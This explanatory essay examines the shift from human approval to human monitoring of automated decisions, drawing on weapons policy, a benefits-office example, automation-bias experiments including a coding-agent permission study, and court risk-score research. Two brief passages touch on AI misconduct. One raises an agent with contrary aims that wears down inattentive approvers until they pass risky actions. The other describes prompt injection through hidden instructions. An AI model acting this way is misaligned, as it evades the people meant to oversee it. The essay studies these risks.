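# Moving from Supervised to Autonomous AI Decisions: Ethics, Fairness and Accountability

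## What changes when a person stops approving and starts monitoring

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people or take actions in the world, with or without human review. Banks use it to assess loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to process claims and armed forces to find targets. In many of these settings, a person once had to approve each result before it took effect. Increasingly, the system acts first and a person monitors it. AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, add to this shift because they produce steps faster than their users can review them.

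Four terms describe the possible arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. With a *human on the loop*, decisions take effect without approval, but a person monitors them and can intervene. In *fully autonomous* operation, nobody monitors the decisions, or the person who does has no practical way to intervene. *Human-in-command* means that people keep the authority to set the system's purpose, choose where to use it and shut it down. This authority applies to the system as a whole, so a ministry can be in command of a system even if nobody monitors its individual decisions.

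### Where the terms come from

The loop comes from engineering, where a sensor measures what a machine is doing, a controller works out a correction, an actuator applies it, and the sensor measures again. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied supervisory control, in which a computer runs that loop by itself while a human operator gives it occasional instructions and receives information back. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest that one of Sheridan's diagrams may be among the earliest to show a person in such a loop. They think the metaphor fits decisions about people badly, because the outcome does not normally flow back to where the information came from. A sensor registers when a robot arm misses its target, but an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit claim gets no such signal unless the claimant complains. They also distinguish control from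 information. Someone whom a colleague keeps "in the loop" is informed but not expected to act, and an official with a dashboard can easily end up in the same position.

Debate over weapons made the terms familiar. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how they select targets and fire: only on a human command (in the loop), under an operator who can override them (on the loop), or without any human input (out of the loop). It also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator supervises it so little that it is effectively out of the loop. C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, leaves little time for supervision. Its operator has half a second to override it, according to the military analyst Peter Singer, who is quoted in the report.

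Two days later, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, set different rules for similar categories. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, could use lethal force. Human-supervised weapons could select their own targets only to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and could not select people. Other autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. Senior officials could approve exceptions. All the weapons had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept when it replaced the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) raised the question of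 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet that standard, which the directive leaves open.

The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It does appear in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. That doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

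Civilian policy usually refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Union's expert group on AI, which list human-in-command alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Later writers apply these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems and recommends a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high. Its example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop.

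AI agents have further mixed the meanings of "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that the term now combines the roles of preventing unintended harm (from aviation), authorising consequential actions (from weapons) and providing corrections that help train the model (from machine learning). Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three at once.

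### Two scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which is about remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the levels as *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists them and pairs each with the arrangement it roughly matches.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
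|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No automation |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Human-in-the-loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human-in-the-loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human-in-the-loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human-in-the-loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human-on-the-loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Human-on-the-loop |
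| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | On the loop only if the person keeps asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Close to fully autonomous |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Fully autonomous |

The important difference is between levels 5 and 6, because if the operator falls asleep, the work stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objected that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. He wanted designers to aim for high levels of both. A benefits system could calculate every award by itself and still let officials change its rules, see the reasons for each result and undo it. Sheridan had already worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens to split automation into four stages: acquiring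 information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An office might fully automate the gathering of bank records but have staff choose who gets paid.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the user's role instead. An *operator* plans the work, and the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot get further alone, needs a password or has reached an action that requires sign-off. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted these levels, with more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

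Some of the names can be misleading. An approver in this scheme approves only certain actions, so most of the agent's steps take effect without anyone's consent. An observer has less power than a human on the loop normally would, because they can only shut the agent off entirely and cannot correct individual steps. The "user" may be another AI agent.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, for example, describes the Altius drone, which can execute a whole mission by itself and which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In the field, the operator reportedly still makes the final call on each target. An organisation therefore still has to decide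 how much a system should do alone, even when the system can do the whole task.

Both scales describe the machine and the person who works with it. Neither has a place for the person whom the decision is about.

### A benefits office with 1,000 claims a day

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and a system recommends an answer to each (all figures here are illustrative). At first, an official must sign every recommendation. One official working eight hours without a break would have just under 29 seconds per file, enough time to sign it but do little else. So suppose the office employs twenty officials, who each have between nine and ten minutes per file.

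Later the office lets the system issue decisions directly. One official stays to monitor a dashboard and opens only the files the system flags, for example because the sum is large or the system's confidence is low. Sending a case to a person under such a condition is called *escalation*. If the system flags 50 files a day, the official again has between nine and ten minutes for each, but only if they spend no time on the dashboard.

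When officials approved each decision, they reviewed it before the claimant was paid or refused, so a mistake caught then only made the claimant wait. Officials who monitor see the decision after the letter has gone out. Claimants benefit from no longer waiting for a signature. Claims used to pile up when officials fell ill, but with monitoring, an official's absence doesn't delay any decision, including a wrong refusal.

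The official also sees different information. Someone signing a claim reads one person's wage slips, rent agreement and covering letter. A dashboard shows totals, and a steady refusal rate of 12 per cent looks the same whether or not the office is refusing the right people. But if refusals double in one district overnight, twenty officials with fifty files each may well miss it, while the official with the dashboard has a chance of noticing.

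Undoing a mistake becomes harder. An official who disagreed with a decision used to withhold the signature, and the decision did not take effect. Now the official has to find the case, reopen it and pay arrears, which won't restore a flat the claimant has lost in the meantime. If the fault lies in the system and not in one file, the official may be able to switch the system off, but a junior official will hesitate to do so because it also stops everyone else's payments.

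No person sees the other 950 claimants a day, who account for 237,500 decisions over 250 working days. If the system gets 2 in 100 of these decisions wrong, it makes 19 errors a day. Low-confidence flags will not catch the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, if the system confuses a claimant's earnings record with that of someone who has the same name, the file will look complete and the refusal clear-cut. That claimant can reach an official only by complaining, which takes time, some command of official language and a suspicion that something has gone wrong. A claimant who is overpaid may not suspect an error, and may first learn of it years later when told to repay the money.

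### Why approving and monitoring both wear people down

A fair comparison with the second arrangement shouldn't assume that the twenty signing officials judge every file independently. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official who sees the recommendation first tends to judge the file around it, and disagreeing requires an explanation and more work than clicking to agree. Officials who move to monitoring are still subject to this bias whenever a flagged file comes with a suggested answer.

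Monitoring adds the difficulty of staying vigilant. The official has to watch for a failure that rarely happens, so their attention drifts and they lose what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing and why.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness decay, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can, partly because they think people are unreliable, and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which are often the hard ones. Operators lose their skills through lack of practice, and they also have to check the work of a machine that management installed because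 it was supposed to do the work better than they did.

In the benefits office, the remaining official spends each day on the fifty strangest files and has not decided an ordinary claim for years. A successor who joins after the change may never have decided one. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to doubt that either official would catch many of the system's errors. It does not show that officials caught more errors when they signed off each decision. Experiments on reviewers would have to test that.

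### Deciding to step back, and drifting there

In the example, the office changed its rule on purpose. Such a change has a date and a person who ordered it, and it may also have written reasons that others can test. If the change goes badly, the office can restore the old rule.

An office can also slip into something close to monitoring without anyone deciding that it should. The queue grows, the recommendations are usually right, and officials who once took nine minutes per file take four, then one. Someone adds a button that approves a whole page at once, though every claim still carries a signature. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who answer so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. Feng and colleagues raise the worse possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this inattention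 and gradually get the user to approve risky actions. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for advertising the human in the loop while leaving unclear what that human does.

Drift is probably the worse of the two for accountability, even when the error rate is identical, because the record lists the official who barely looked but not whoever let the queue grow. Drift is also hard to detect, since a falling *override rate* (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject) is as consistent with an excellent system as with inattentive staff. Time spent per file is better evidence of inattention. Where legal obligations depend on whether human involvement was meaningful, drift can change an office's legal position before its managers notice.

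A benefits office that stops having a person sign each decision, whether openly or by neglect, must answer three questions. Which decisions can be made without a person's approval, when, and on what evidence? What does the office owe the people affected, especially the 950 a day whose files nobody opens? Who is accountable when one of those decisions is wrong?

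## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes a working benefits system makes, so nobody can say exactly how many its officials catch. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a mistake among correct outputs and counting how many reviewers let it through. They can also run the machine alone on the same cases to see what the reviewers added.

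### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in which the company compared the two modes. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

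A research vendor recruited testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only the tester or only the classifier, and the other cells of this table are calculated by subtraction.

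| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People are often kept alongside an automated check to catch what it misses. Here the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. Six refusals are too few to support strong conclusions, but requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

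Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was randomised. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been the ones who click fastest. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the testers' low refusal rate, because roughly five in six approved the command even early in a session.

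The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers still did badly. Each saw only one planted command. With 1,053 testers, that is enough to put the average between roughly 12 and 16 per cent, but we can't tell whether someone who missed the first command would have caught a second. The command was also clearly dangerous, so the experiment mostly measured whether people were reading. We can learn little from it about commands that look harmless and do damage only in a particular setting.

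Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent and wants it to run for longer without interruption. It also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier blocked *harmless* commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent but be useless. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These instructions might tell the agent to fetch a software package before running some tests, a command that would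 look routine to a person and perhaps to a classifier too.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its results if people read a few important requests differently from a stream of small ones. Its usage data give some sign that they do, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

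### Doctors and wrong advice

Wrong advice from a machine affects doctors with years of training in the relevant judgement, as well as paid testers, who might be suspected of not caring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on this, now a few years old. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

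Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. A later breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found much less automation bias among residents with more training, though it tested only 20 residents and used written case descriptions instead of images. Dratsch's figures don't carry over directly to hospitals either, because the study didn't test a real product, and a clinic would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases.

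In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with help from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4 per cent of the time.

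Citations made a large difference. Physicians accepted correct advice 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. They resisted *incorrect* advice 92 per cent of the time without a citation and only 35 per cent with one. So a citation made the physicians more trusting whether or not the advice deserved it. Whether that is good overall depends on the model. Suppose that in each disagreement either the physician or the model is right, and let *p* be the share in which it is the model. The physicians then end up with the right answer in 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*) of the disagreements without citations and in 0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) with them. The second figure is higher once *p* passes 0.57. With a model that is usually right when the two disagree, citations would improve the average result while making the physician a much worse safeguard against its mistakes.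 (The comparison sorts answers by whether they carried a citation, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.)

There is, however, decent evidence from real clinics that physicians don't copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. A program trained to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't could do little better than guess, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The trial doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment, which the vignette experiments test.

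### When adding a person makes the result worse

An experiment that counts only missed errors can make reviewers look better or worse than they are, because reviewers also change answers that were right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reported each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

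On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting input from the AI, which is roughly what the signing officials in the benefits office do.

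One set of experiments in the pool shows the split well because it used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at it can't tell which of the machine's answers to change.

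When a system is already accurate, human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the benefits system gets 980 of 1,000 claims right. An official who catches half of the 20 errors corrects 10 decisions. But if the same official wrongly overturns just 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, that adds almost 20 errors, and the office ends up with about 30 mistakes instead of 20. Some mistakes do more harm than others, however. An official who only ever changed refusals to payments would make some wrong payments but might spare many claimants an eviction. An office therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

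Most of those experiments used older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, screen and read new papers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the evidence. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and people checked only a small amount of the agents' work. Even so, better AI does not seem to have made people better at correcting its errors, on average.

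Both analyses cover only what the experimenters chose to measure, mostly speed, accuracy and quality, and an agency may want a human reviewer for other reasons. But an agency that keeps a person to reduce errors should know whether that person is better than the system at the task. If not, the experiments suggest that, on average, the approval step will make the results worse.

### Reviewers who bring their own preferences

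People expect accuracy from a human reviewer, and they also hope the reviewer will notice when a system is treating a group unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with people who do such work for a living.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each did a simulated job, adding up numbers for five minutes, and took a simulated loan, receiving money that they could partly return to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict performance from personal characteristics. Barring the "fair" models from using gender and nationality, which the "generic" models could use, lowered accuracy from about 92 to 85 per cent.

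In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with a fair AI or with a generic one. They told participants who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

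Participants followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. That reading is fair but incomplete, because advice that participants ignored nearly half the time still did harm by reversing the direction of the gender bias. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are removing discrimination.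 They may be overriding the system to get the candidates they prefer.

Participants earned money for picking good performers, and the generic models were more accurate, so participants had a financial reason to go along with the discrimination. That incentive may be realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for more guidance on when to override. In the Commission's own summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

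In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people accept advice more easily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it about as often as those who believed it came from a human expert, which is evidence against automation bias. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This *selective adherence* did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, although it is sometimes cited as a finding about officials. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials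 more alert to discrimination. If so, the tendency is not fixed.

### Remedies

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, reviews tests of whether explaining a system's reasons corrects misplaced trust. It finds that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice even when it is wrong. In one series of five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In the benefits office, "refused because of earnings in March" would help if the official could open the March wage slip with one click. If the official had to reconstruct the claimant's income from bank records, the explanation would probably just make the refusal seem better founded. A medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI as its answers become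 harder to check.

The two meta-analyses differ slightly on explanations. The 2024 one found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. But this measure compares people who had AI help with people who had none, and people can improve on it just by accepting more advice from a system that is usually right, without catching more of its errors.

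*Cognitive forcing* makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by delaying the system's recommendation or making people commit to an answer before they see it. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence, three versions of forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most.

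Judging first has the most intuitive appeal, because someone who has already reached a view cannot have based it on the machine's. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), compared physicians who got the AI's opinion first with physicians who used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and took longer over them. The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. A benefits office that wanted an independent human judgement on each of its 1,000 claims would have to pay for nearly as much of its officials' time as it did before it bought the system.

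Participants in one experiment did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Researchers described the experiment in The Parliament Magazine, where they argued for compulsory tests of human oversight.

Planted test cases let an organisation measure how many known errors its reviewers catch, which an override rate cannot do. They are not meant to change how a reviewer thinks about each case. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. Anthropic's experiment applied the same method to approval prompts, with one planted item for each person. It measured attention but did not test whether regularly planting cases improves it. Regular planting might help if reviewers knew that some cases were tests and heard afterwards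 which ones they had missed, but reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases.

Dividing the task between the person and the machine may be a more promising change. In the 2024 analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments gave each of them separate parts in advance, too few for a clear result. By 2026 there was more evidence, and dividing the work was associated with better results on both of the analysis's comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the association, but it fits the hotel and bird results. A person adds most when they know something the system doesn't, so an official who phones a claimant about a missing document adds more than one who rereads the form the system has just read.

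### How the decision looks to the person it affects

All these experiments study the reviewer, but others ask people to imagine being the applicant or claimant and test whether human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. In 2022, Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 empirical studies of perceived algorithmic fairness and found that researchers had defined and measured it in very different ways and had worked almost entirely in Western democracies. Any general claim about whether people prefer a human decision-maker is therefore uncertain.

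In an experiment published in 2023, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman described business decisions made by algorithm to participants and varied the importance of the decision, the data the firm used, the outcome and the safeguards. Notices and impact assessments did not generally make the decisions seem more legitimate, but a right of appeal did when the outcome was bad. Neither an appeal nor a good outcome could make up for a decision that relied on race or on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week.

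Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested human oversight directly in the same year, with 267 participants and a fictional loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. This is only one experiment, and people who have really lost a loan may feel differently from people reading about it. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a human signature reassures people even when reviewers catch few errors. If applicants care more about being able to challenge a decision, an understaffed office might do better to move some staff from signing files to hearing complaints.

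Perceived fairness is a flawed goal because an office could raise it by advertising an appeal route that almost never changes a decision, at least until claimants found out. These experiments can help an office choose between safeguards already known to work, but they can't show whether a safeguard works.

### From an hour in the laboratory to months at a desk

Experiments isolate causes well. When participants are randomly assigned to use a biased AI, a difference in hiring choices must come from the AI or from chance, and chance is an unlikely explanation with 1,411 participants. Such evidence is rare in real offices because the staff who use a system most also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

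These experiments probably overstate how well an official monitoring a system would catch its errors, for two reasons. First, most participants were *in* the loop: they were given a case and asked for an answer. An official *on* the loop must first notice that a case needs attention, which is harder, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about it. Second, errors were far more common than in a good working system, and people tend to miss rare things more often than common ones. Dratsch's radiologists met a wrong suggestion in 12 cases out of 40, whereas the benefits system makes 2 mistakes in 100.

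Other differences may help the monitor. An official who has used a system for months may know that it makes mistakes about seasonal workers, and may have colleagues to ask. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used some knowledge of the system, such as looking for its typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not test accuracy, but these approaches need the kind of knowledge that people build up on the job.

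People can also lose their skills on the job, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which continued use of AI was associated with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. For instance, experienced developers who supervise coding agents start to trust that an agent will do what its plan says and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Rotating staff and having them practise the task without the system are sensible responses, but an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether they work. The meta-analyses cannot show this either, because their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

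An office can use its own queue to test how well its staff catch the machine's errors. If it planted one error a day among the fifty files that its remaining official opens, it would have about 100 results after five months, enough to estimate the official's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Another five months of results would show whether the rate had fallen sharply. The test would not cover the 950 files that the official never opens.

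## Human reviewers in courts, child protection and hiring

A catch rate counts all errors equally, so it doesn't show who benefits from the corrections. An official could catch half of a system's mistakes by correcting nearly every wrong refusal of a native speaker and hardly any of the system's other mistakes. To find out whether human review makes results fairer, and for whom, researchers have to compare the machine's recommendations with the reviewers' decisions for each group. Some American courts and child-protection agencies have kept the records needed for this comparison.

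The records lack some outcomes because the decision itself determines which ones can be observed. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant instead of ordering jail. Likewise, an employer never finds out how good a rejected applicant would have been. Researchers can still compare how often judges released people from different groups, but they have much more difficulty identifying which decisions were mistakes.

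### Kentucky: the same recommendation, followed unequally

Soon after an arrest, an American judge sets the terms of the defendant's release before trial, which may include posting money first (money bail). In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants whom a scoring tool rated as a low or moderate risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges already had the ratings, and they were free to ignore the new recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime.

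A 2024 version of the paper breaks down about 142,000 cases by race. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31.2 per cent of white defendants and 29.8 per cent of Black defendants. Afterwards, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get it. Albright calculates that the gap would have been 3.3 points if the recommendation alone had decided every case. That smaller gap reflects Black defendants' higher average risk scores. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

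Defendants with the same score may still differ in ways that a judge can see but the score leaves out. Such differences could explain the gap only if they began to matter in June 2011, because low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received similar bail until then.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright accounted for how much each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A court that audited its judges one at a time might therefore find each of them fairly even-handed and miss the statewide gap. It is unclear why these judges responded less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that the recommendation may protect them less from political criticism in racially mixed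 areas, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

Following the recommendation every time would have narrowed the gap, but judges had set money bail for the extra defendants who would have been released without it, so nobody knows how many of them would have missed court or been rearrested. The reform's effect on judges also faded. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had gone, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020).

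### Virginia: leniency for the young

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this advice less than half the time. Low-scoring defendants got shorter sentences and high-scoring ones got longer sentences, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

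Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it pushes the score up, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. The tool's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12 per cent. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

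Black defendants did not get the same protection. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Disparities grew in the courts that the tool influenced most. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, reports that Black defendants' chance of incarceration in these courts rose by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 17 per cent, relative to otherwise equivalent white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges in these courts were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

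Removing the judges' discretion would not clearly have helped. A simulation of full compliance with the tool suggested slightly larger racial disparities, though that result was not robust. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Whether Virginia's judges made the tool fairer therefore depends on the group considered and the weight given to reducing total incarceration.

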